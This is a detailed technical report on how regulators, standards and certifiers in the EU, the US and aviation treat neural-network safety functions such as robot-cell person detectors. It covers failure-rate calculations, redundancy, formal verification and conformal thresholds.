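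The wording mostly supports TÜV AI.Lab's interpretation. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and other provisions mention the machine's "learning phase". Both phrases suggest a machine that changes after it is sold. According to the preamble, the rule is also not meant to cover software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed automatic functions.

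However, that exclusion has two conditions, and a frozen detector arguably meets only the first: it can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its rule for recognising people. The preamble's reasons for the stricter treatment also support Intertek's reading. They are the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and freezing a network does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty. The regulation forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation, so few makers are likely to sell a safety function that keeps learning.

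The disagreement between the inspection companies suggests that the regulation's terms are harder to understand from a technical perspective than Mahler (2024) expected in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how the terms are interpreted. Intertek's reading would create more work for inspection companies. TÜV AI.Lab used its reading to argue for keeping machinery fully under the AI Act, which would also have required assessments.

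How much the answer matters depends on how the detector is sold, because Part B separately lists protective devices that detect people.

| How the frozen detector is sold | If frozen models count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, as a safety component | Notified body always required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Built into the maker's own robot arm | Notified body always required, for the detector only | The maker may assess the arm alone |

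For now, a separately sold detector will probably need assessment by a notified body whatever the answer. In April 2026, participants in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) raised concerns that existing standards covered the new AI requirements only partly, and guidance was still pending. For a detector built into the arm, the answer determines whether any independent body must assess it.

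The Commission's experts, including a subgroup on AI, are writing a non-binding guide to the regulation. Only the EU's courts can settle the question definitively.

### What the machine must do

The consolidated text has three special requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. These control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. They must also record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the maker must keep that data for a year. Finally, it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

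An assessor could check all three at the gearbox bench, for example by trying to make the arm leave its permitted space and then inspecting the log. But an arm can stay within that space and still strike a worker who has entered it.

Under a broader rule that applies to every machine, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A literal reading would rule out any detector that might ever miss a person, along with much conventional software. However, the European Parliament and Council accept that the state of the art may not allow a maker to meet every objective, in which case the machine must come as close as possible. The assessor still has to decide whether it comes close enough.

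The rules also affect retraining. The maker must consider planned software updates in the risk assessment, and the machine must keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a factory retrains the detector in a way the maker did not plan, and this creates a hazard that calls for new guards or changes to the safety controls, the factory takes on the maker's legal duties and must arrange a new conformity assessment.

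Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, and a notified body can issue a supplementary one that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both. The Commission and the standards bodies have been checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new law. They plan to attach restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement, so a standard that a maker already follows may no longer cover the learned part of a machine.

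### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if two conditions are met: the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and product law requires a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot. According to the draft, the second condition is met even if the maker may apply harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, so products in Part B can also be high-risk.

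High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements were due to apply directly to machinery. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Digital Omnibus |
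|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements for AI in machinery | Apply directly | The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation |
| Date for AI in regulated products, including machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Date for separately listed high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Meaning of "safety function" | Not defined | A function intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property |

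EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, expects that machine makers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Act still applies in part, because it determines which AI systems are high-risk. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

The machinery change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, which represents German occupational safety interests in standardisation. Parliament had wanted to move other products as well, arguing that their own laws already dealt with AI. TÜV AI.Lab checked the laws for 12 product sectors and found AI-specific requirements only for machinery, where they covered only a few aspects. It warned that moving the sectors out would leave a regulatory gap of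 five to ten years.

The final law moved only machinery and set a deadline, so the gap should be much shorter. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a learned safety function will be subject to the Machinery Regulation but not to the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, this gap would have ended in August 2027.

The new definition of a safety function makes it easier to classify the networks at the bench. A network that only chooses the next part is not a safety component if its failure cannot endanger anyone. The person detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. An arm that learned all its movements has a different purpose, but it also counts because the Act includes AI whose failure would endanger people, and this arm could crush a hand.

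The dispute over whether frozen models count as self-evolving also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. These requirements will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, which depends on whether product law requires a third-party assessment. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, a frozen detector built into a robot arm could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new requirements. A maker could then face lighter rules for building a detector into its own robot than for selling the same detector as a component.

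### The United States has no approval before sale

A US company can sell a workplace robot without federal approval of its safety around people. Separate rules apply to parts such as radios and lasers. Workplace safety law puts the main duty on employers, who must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty. It has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules require employers to guard dangerous machines and cut off their power during maintenance. Although the US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, inspectors can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. If a learned detector fails and the arm injures a worker, OSHA can fine the employer afterwards, and the worker may be able to sue the robot's maker.

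Private testing fills part of the gap. OSHA generally requires electrical equipment in workplaces to be "acceptable", which usually means that a recognised laboratory such as UL has tested and listed it. Custom-made equipment can qualify on the maker's own test data. An ordinary electrical listing mainly covers fire and electric shock, so it is little evidence that a robot will detect a person. Customers and insurers can demand further testing, and a maker can seek it as a selling point. UL's assessment of the SR-1 safety system went further than an ordinary listing by covering the system's performance level.

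Since 1988, OSHA has allowed a mechanical press to start automatically when a light curtain detects that the operator's hands have left the danger zone, but only if an organisation recognised by OSHA has validated the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had applied for recognition, so employers could not use the method. The EU's rule for learned safety functions could likewise prevent their use if notified bodies are unwilling to assess them.

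### Three ways to use AI around a safety function

Laws leave most technical detail to standards. The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, which describes three ways to combine AI with functional safety. At the gearbox bench, they could look like this:

- **AI inside the safety function.** A neural network detects the worker and stops the arm.
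- **A conventional safety function around AI.** A learned planner moves the arm, and a laser scanner and safety controller stop it.
- **AI as a development tool.** An engineer uses AI to write code for the safety controller, which then runs without AI.

The report then assigns each use of AI a level based on how closely the AI is involved in safety. Levels A and B each have two versions, depending on whether the function can make decisions automatically.

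| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network detects the worker and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network warns a technician that the scanner's window is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | An AI tool writes the code that stops the arm |
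| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code for the dirty-window warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner often moves towards the worker, so the scanner has to stop the arm more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer checks finished gearboxes for scratches |

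Level C is easy to overlook. A certified scanner can still stop an arm that has a bad planner, but it has to stop the arm more often, and the scanner could fail each time.

A second scale classifies the technology by how well engineers can assess it. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. A network with so few inputs that a developer can check every combination might qualify. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that would reduce the risk enough. A person detector with frozen weights might belong here if its maker could supply enough test data and monitoring. For Class III technology, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A robot arm that learned all its movements and has no independent safety function would probably be in Class III.

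The two scales help a maker and a certifier agree on what they are discussing, but they don't determine whether the detector should be approved. Someone still has to decide whether the additional methods are sufficient, which is the difference between Class II and Class III. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so no product can conform to it. CEN ISO/TR 22100-5 (CEN, 2022), a related report on machinery, helps makers include machine learning in a risk assessment but does not address safety functions that use AI.

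The planned successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the missing requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples, and all were still drafts in 2025. A technical specification can contain requirements that a certifier checks, but it has less standing than an international standard. Publication alone would not give makers a presumption of conformity in the EU.

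### How aviation handles the same problem

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance than machinery regulators. The guidance divides AI into three levels. At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by highlighting a runway on a pilot's display. At Level 2, a person and an AI system work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions under the person's oversight. At Level 3, called advanced automation, the AI decides and acts by itself. A person can still step in at Level 3A but not at 3B.

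The person detector at the bench would be closest to Level 3B, because it has to stop the arm before anyone could intervene. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers only Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised and unsupervised learning (in which a model finds patterns in unlabeled data), but leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA also expected to limit early approvals for parts that need either of the two highest levels of development assurance, which apply where an error could contribute to the most serious accidents. TÜV Austria likewise started with supervised learning and lower risks.

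EASA's method for the learned part is called learning assurance. It adds a second V to the V of conventional software development, which turns the process into a W:

1. The developer specifies what the model must do and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. The developer collects and labels data, then checks that the data are accurate and represent those conditions.
3. The developer trains the model and tests it on separate data.
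4. The developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
5. The developer tests the converted model again, because conversion can change its behaviour.
6. The developer checks the model against the original requirements and tests it as part of the whole system.

The fourth and fifth steps would also matter at the bench. A developer might train the detector on powerful computers using 32-bit numbers, then compress its weights to 8 bits to run on a small processor beside the robot. The compressed version could miss a worker whom the original only just detected, so testing the original would not show that the installed version is safe.

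In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which again cover Levels 1 and 2. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE had been working since 2019 on a joint industry standard for developing such systems, ED-324/ARP6983, but had not yet published it. Aviation is therefore ahead of machinery in describing how to develop a learned function, but its guidance still excludes AI that acts alone.

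The AI Act is also more loosely linked to aviation than to machinery. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Parliament and Council corrected the law in 2026 so that this duty covers more kinds of aviation rules, but set no deadline. For machinery, the Commission must make sure its new rules reflect the requirements, and the rules must apply by August 2028.

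### Which texts contain a usable test?

A certifier needs something to measure, a way to measure it and a pass mark. The main texts supply these to very different degrees.

| Text | What a certifier could check | What the certifier must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Whether the arm stays in its permitted space and keeps the required records | How often the detector may miss a person |
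| AI Act's high-risk requirements | Whether the maker documented its data and stated the system's accuracy | Which level of accuracy is "appropriate" |
| TR 5469 | Nothing, because it contains no requirements | Which class and usage level apply, and which methods are sufficient |
| EASA's guidance | Whether the developer completed each step of learning assurance | Whether the data and test results are good enough for the particular use |

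EASA's guidance comes closest, because it connects the model's required performance to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. It still sets no general error rate for detectors, and a single rate would not make sense, because a missed runway marking may be harmless in one system and fatal in another.

Machine builders already have hourly failure limits, but these are hard to apply to learned functions. Intertek (2025) writes that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 were not designed for non-deterministic logic. However, a frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the real obstacle is its lack of traceability.

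A certifier could borrow the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and apply it to missed people. If a worker approaches the arm ten times an hour and every miss is dangerous, the detector may miss at most one approach in ten million:

10⁻⁶ failures per hour ÷ 10 approaches per hour = 10⁻⁷ failures per approach

This would give the certifier a clear pass mark, though none of the texts requires it. A maker could reasonably object that no standard applies the hourly limit to the mistakes of conventional safety software.

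## Has a neural network been certified to detect people near a machine?

A neural network has probably been certified to detect people near a machine, but only at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL). Person detection is the clearest test of whether certifiers will accept a learned safety function, because people can label the correct answers and a mistake could kill someone. In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced a certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that detects people near a machine. If someone is in a critical zone, it can stop the machine, keep it from starting or warn the operator. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), NeuraSafe meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and is the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind.

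### What Invanta's certificate covers

Invanta did not name the certifier in its announcement. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade newspaper, reports that it was "TÜV", a name several competing inspection companies share. The newspaper describes NeuraSafe as a replacement for fences around robots. The factory defines an orange zone, where a person's presence slows the robot, and a red zone, where it stops the robot. Unlike a laser barrier, the sensor is supposed to ignore passing trolleys and drops of water. It also watches the whole area, so it could detect a worker accidentally locked inside a fence.

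The neural network appears to be part of the safety function. Brno Region describes Invanta's sensor as a box with a camera, a computing unit whose neural network analyses the images, and an electronic module that signals the machine. If NeuraSafe has the same design, the module can stop the machine only after the network has detected a person.

It is less clear whether the certifier tested how often the network misses people or concentrated on the electronics, the self-tests and the development process. A SIL 1 rating does not settle this, because the standard sets no failure rate for software. Showing by testing that the network meets the SIL 1 limit would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous miss. Invanta has sold more than 70 units of an earlier sensor, NeuraSmart, and 70 sensors running nonstop would reach that total in about six months. But somebody would have to notice every miss,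 and results from NeuraSmart would be weak evidence about the newer sensor.

A buyer would learn more from a test under IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people. BSI's edition emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects people and how its surroundings affect this, as well as how reliable its parts are. A revised version was in draft in 2026.

Other safety cameras have higher ratings, but the ratings do not show whether a camera uses machine learning. The older SafetyEYE, which is no longer on sale, was suitable for SIL 2 and PL d, according to Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system*. It detected objects entering zones that the user had defined. SafetySight Iridio, which helps prevent a machine from restarting while an operator is in the danger area, also has a design rating of SIL 2 and PL d, according to all about automation. It would be a stronger precedent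 than NeuraSafe if it uses a neural network. The German company LUIS advertises "the world's first safe AI camera", which does use a neural network, but it only warns a vehicle's driver, and LUIS states no SIL or PL for it.

### A missed image and a missed person

Developers usually report how many people a detector misses per image. The certifier needs to know how often the detector fails to stop the robot arm in time when someone approaches, and that rate can be very different.

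The same miss rate per image can produce different delays in detecting a worker. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and the network misses a person in 12 of 10,000 images, a rate of 0.12%. If the misses occur in 12 different approaches, each delays detection by a thirtieth of a second, during which the worker walks about 5 cm. If all 12 occur in a row during one approach, the delay is 0.4 seconds and the worker walks 64 cm.

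In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a 2026 white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues tried to convert misses per image into a performance level. They mounted three cameras on the ceiling of a laboratory that imitates a production hall, where a robot arm had to stop for people but keep working when automated vehicles passed. The deliberately difficult test set had 2,520 images, with some people hidden behind objects or completely covered by clothing. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people in the set, or about 25%.

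The detector needed PL b, which allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues proposed combining consecutive images, so that the system would miss a person only if the network missed them in every image:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9

They acknowledge that this works only if the misses are statistically independent, but their own examples suggest they are not. The network had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and another carrying a large box, and both would look much the same nine images later. If the network cannot recognise someone in a fire protection suit, it will miss that person however many images it takes. If one approach in 100 is by such a person, the system will miss at least 1% of approaches. At the gearbox bench, where the worker approaches ten times an hour, that is at least one miss every ten hours on average.

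The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine images with a limit per hour. If misses were independent and each approach produced nine images, the system would miss about four approaches in a million. At ten approaches an hour, that is 4 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, four times the PL b limit. If misses were independent, 12 images per approach would be enough for PL d. A detector that misses one person in four seems unlikely to reach PL d with three more images, so nearly all of the apparent safety comes from assuming independence.

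Waiting for more images also takes time. At 30 images a second, nine images take 0.3 seconds, which would add 78 cm to the required distance at the bench.

The hourly rate also depends on how often people use or approach the machine. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) designed a camera system for a gate in front of a rotating machine in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE. When the network recognises the face of an authorised person, the system unlocks the gate and puts the machine into a low-energy mode. Despite the thesis's title, the network is not meant to detect just anyone near the machine.

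The system was meant to admit at most 1% of unauthorised people and was expected to be used about ten times a year. Even if every user were unauthorised, it would open the gate wrongly once in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is just above the SIL 1 limit. At the bench, the same 1% error rate would cause a miss every ten hours.

The best version of the network was 97% accurate. That figure counts both refusing authorised people and admitting unauthorised people as errors, but only the second is dangerous. The first dataset contained 1,800 images, mostly of two people. Its "unknown" category had only 300 images, including empty backgrounds and objects, so the result is weak evidence that the system would keep out strangers.

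### Do different networks make different mistakes?

A developer can add more detectors instead of collecting more images. *KoARob*, by Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif at the University of Augsburg, describes a system that combines three neural networks to protect a worker who inspects returned parcels. A robot lifts each parcel from a pallet and puts it on the worker's table while five stereo cameras film the worker. The system stops the robot if it comes too close to the worker's head, torso or hands, with a different minimum distance for each.

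The three detectors use different methods in the hope that they will fail in different situations. The first finds each person, then locates their joints and combines several camera views to place them in space. It can miss someone completely if only a few joints are visible. The second finds people and joints in one step and estimates their depth by comparing views. The third finds only visible joints and gets their distance from depth images, so it can work with a single camera but performs worse when the depth data are poor.

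Bermuth and colleagues tested them on 1,100 labelled images of ten people:

| Detector | People found | Joints located to within 50 cm | Detections that matched nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first, then joints | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Person and joints together | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| Visible joints and depth images | 100% | 97.9% | 11.1% |

They then tried two ways of combining the results. The first stops the robot whenever the detectors disagree about the number of people or the position of their joints, which would have happened in 21% of the images. The second treats a position as occupied if any detector reports a joint there. This located every joint to within 30 cm, but about 12% of the reported joints were more than 50 cm from a real one, so the robot would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

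Bermuth and colleagues describe the result as "100% reliability", though only over a short time. The test was too small to support a much stronger claim. It used runs of consecutive images taken a tenth of a second apart, so many were nearly identical. And if the system could not detect one person in four, for example because of their build or clothing, a random group of ten would still have about a 6% chance of including none of those it would miss.

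How much a second detector helps depends on how many mistakes the two have in common. Suppose each misses one approach in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same approach once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a welding mask that neither has seen in training. Those alone produce a joint miss in one approach out of 20,000:

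0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

Engineers use a similar calculation for hardware, where one power surge can destroy both channels. At ten approaches an hour, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Approaches that both detectors miss | Average running time per joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 hours (about 11 years) |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 9,100 hours (about a year) |
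| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours (about 4 days) |

Adding a third detector with the same blind spot would not improve the result in the 5% row much. Even fully independent detectors would only just meet the SIL 1 limit. To reach PL d, the pair may miss no more than one approach in ten million. If each detector missed one approach in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand of those misses would have to come from a common cause to meet that limit.

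Experience with ordinary software suggests that some overlap is likely. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different programmers made mistakes there.

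Another problem with neural networks is that developers often train them on the same or similar public images. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann found in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that image-classification networks with different designs failed on the same images far more often than chance would explain. They did not study person detectors, so the 5% for a robot cell cannot come from their result.

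The Augsburg test could not measure the overlap either. The first two detectors missed 0.4% and 0.7% of people, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed the same person about 0.03 times in 1,100 images. It would therefore be unsurprising to find no joint misses, even if the detectors shared many of their rarer mistakes. A developer would need a much larger test, preferably one that concentrates on difficult clothing and poses.

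A second detector that works on a different principle should make fewer of the same mistakes as the neural network. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes the project behind the white paper. The project backs up the network with conventional motion detection, which can detect a moving person whom the network misses because of a protective suit, but not someone standing still. Motion detection also can't tell a person from a vehicle, so if any movement stops the arm, passing vehicles will stop it too, which the factory wanted to avoid. If the network can override the motion detector when it identifies a vehicle, misidentifying a person as a vehicle can again put them in danger.

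The project uses three zones, and the arm runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone a person is in. In late 2025, its researchers discussed the prototype with robot users and TÜV representatives. Fraunhofer IKS still calls the safety of AI components "an open issue".

### A correct detection can come too late

More elaborate networks can give more useful information, but they are often slower. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, Bricher and Müller (2025) compared four kinds of network on a robot that tightened three screws on an engine block beside a worker. The arm slowed when the worker came close, and its permitted speed depended on which part of the body it might hit.

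| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the person | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 25.6 s |
| Position of each joint | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No sensor, always slow | – | – | 35.1 s |

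The robot still finished about 15% faster with the slowest network than with the laser scanner, because the network located body parts precisely and the arm did not have to slow down as much. At the gearbox bench, though, the arm has to stop. If the whole 0.81 seconds counted as reaction time, the required distance would grow from 1.09 m to about 2.9 m.

Reliability was a bigger problem than speed. When the person was moving or lifting a box, the simplest method failed to give a usable position in up to 7% of measurements. The joint method lost the right upper arm in 31% of measurements of a person standing 2.5 m away. Bricher and Müller tested only one person and one task. They measured the longest delay over five minutes, but a certifier would need a dependable upper limit on the delay.

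Bricher and Müller call their system a feasibility study and "not a certified or deployable safety system". They revised the paper after a peer reviewer asked them to make this status clear and not to suggest that the system complied with the standard.

### From SIL 1 to PL d

Showing by testing that a system meets PL d would take ten times as many fault-free hours as showing that it meets SIL 1, and the design usually also needs self-tests or a second channel. Self-tests can detect a dead camera or a frozen image, but they cannot easily detect that the network has missed a worker, because its output looks the same as when nobody is there.

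The Augsburg prototype is far from PL d. Bermuth and colleagues put it in category B, the most basic design class in ISO 13849, which cannot exceed PL b. It has three detectors, but they feed into a single channel, and only one program checks the distance to the robot. The automatic tests would catch less than 60% of dangerous failures. Before the system could claim any performance level, its developers would have to show an average of at least three years between dangerous failures. By the rule of three, that takes nine years of faultless running, or one year with nine robots.

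Bermuth and colleagues suggest using a conventional safety system that meets PL d for the most serious hazards, such as the robot moving too fast or leaving its workspace. The neural networks would handle only hazards that require PL b, such as the robot putting a parcel on the worker's hand. They consider the resulting injury minor because the gripper is somewhat flexible and the robot moves slowly enough for the worker to pull away. That reasoning would not apply to a faster arm holding a steel gearbox housing.

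A SIL 1 detector could be enough for a small, slow robot in Class I of ISO 10218. It could also add protection to a machine that already has a fence or scanner. But Invanta says its sensors have protected presses, crushers and robot lines, machines that can cause permanent injuries. If workers often go near such a machine, its main safety function needs at least PL d, so a SIL 1 sensor would not be enough by itself.

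## Can proof, monitoring or a structured argument replace missing test evidence?

Proof, monitoring and structured arguments cannot replace testing for a network that detects people, though a good argument can reduce how much testing the network needs. Showing that the detector at the gearbox bench meets PL d would take about 30 million approaches without a miss. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but only if someone can write the requirement as a formula. Monitoring can stop the arm when the network's confidence is low or it receives an unusual image. A structured argument can show that other parts of the system also help protect people, so the network can be allowed to miss more people than if it worked alone.

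### How to prove something about a network

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a negative y would move an arm towards the worker. The developer therefore wants to prove that y is never negative. Testing a million pairs of inputs would not prove this, because infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

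The quickest method, interval bounds, finds the range of each unit separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs something between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range neither proves nor disproves the requirement. No input can actually produce −1, because the first unit outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, while the second outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1.

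A tighter method replaces the second unit with a straight line that never lies below it, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. This gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

The lower bound improves to −1/2, which is still not enough. Splitting the problem into two cases settles it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit passes its input on, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

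If the developer had instead asked whether y always stays below 1.5, the same search would have found a counterexample, such as x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y is 2.

Each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers therefore tighten the bounds first and split into cases only where uncertainty remains.

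### From aircraft to images

A well-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning instructions to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had tried replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle these networks. It proved that 42 of them never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

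Verification was slow. Checking one requirement took an average of about 2.7 hours for each of the 41 networks on which the verifier succeeded, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. Another requirement turned out to be false for 35 networks. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the proof attempt led them to correct the requirement rather than the networks.

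Verifiers are now much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. "Settled" means that a tool either proved the requirement or found a counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including these:

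| Task | Network | Input values | Problems settled | Requirements proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Safety of simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Object detection | A cut-down YOLOv2 | About 8,000 | 66 of 72 | 66 |
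| Image classification (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 | 0 |

The type of network can matter more than its size. Transformers, the design behind most large AI models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The comparison with VGG16 is not entirely fair, though, because the transformer problems left out images that a simple method could handle. The teams also voted on which problems to include in the main track, so a robot maker cannot assume that the overall success rate of 94% applies to its own network.

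A certifier would also have to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a claimed proof is harder. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to output proofs that another program can check. Such proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant and which came second without a wrong answer.

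Even a correct proof may cover a slightly different network from the one in the robot. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results. If the developer compresses the network, both the proof and the tests must cover the compressed version.

### No formula for a person

The ACAS Xu proofs are useful because the inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is less than 500 metres away" as an inequality, but nobody can define "this image contains a person" as a formula over pixels. Kurzidem and colleagues call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where no exact specification exists, and give "what defines a human?" as their example. Delseny and colleagues treat writing the specification and verifying the network as separate challenges. Solving verification does not help a developer who has no specification to check the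 network against.

Researchers usually prove something narrower, called local robustness, which means that the network's answer for a correctly classified image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the object detection task above, the tool had to prove that at least one box still identified the same object. Such a proof rules out some failures on images nearly identical to the chosen one, but it does not cover images of a different worker, or of the same worker crouching.

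The changes are also tiny compared with what happens in a factory. One set of 100 problems in the competition concerned a camera on an indoor robot. The winner settled 99 of them, but the camera typically moved only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A passing forklift could shake the camera at the bench more than that. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that knowing a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 on one image does little to show how it copes with rain.

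Guaranteeing robustness to larger changes in the image reduces accuracy. For one competition task, researchers trained networks to be easy to verify, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 84% of the original photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Proving that a network is robust also doesn't prove that its answers are correct. If the detector misses a worker in a grey coat, a verifier may well prove that it still misses him after every small change to the image.

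Proof is more likely to work for a robot arm's movements than for its vision. Joint angles and speeds are numbers with a physical meaning, so a requirement such as "the gripper stays within this space" can be written as a formula. For the simple controllers in the table, the requirement had to hold in every state within fixed limits, and it failed for half of the networks. Those systems had at most six input values. An arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint, not counting the worker's position. The proof would also rely on equations for how the arm moves and on a sensor that locates the worker correctly.

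### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a network's confidence scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. It needs a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. Suppose a developer records nine independent approaches to the arm and notes the network's highest confidence that a person is present in each:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.61, 0.22

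The developer will accept a 20% chance of missing the next worker. To find the threshold, the developer counts down k places from the top of the list, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of examples, α is the accepted miss rate, and the brackets mean "round up". With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k is 8, so the arm must stop whenever the confidence reaches 0.61.

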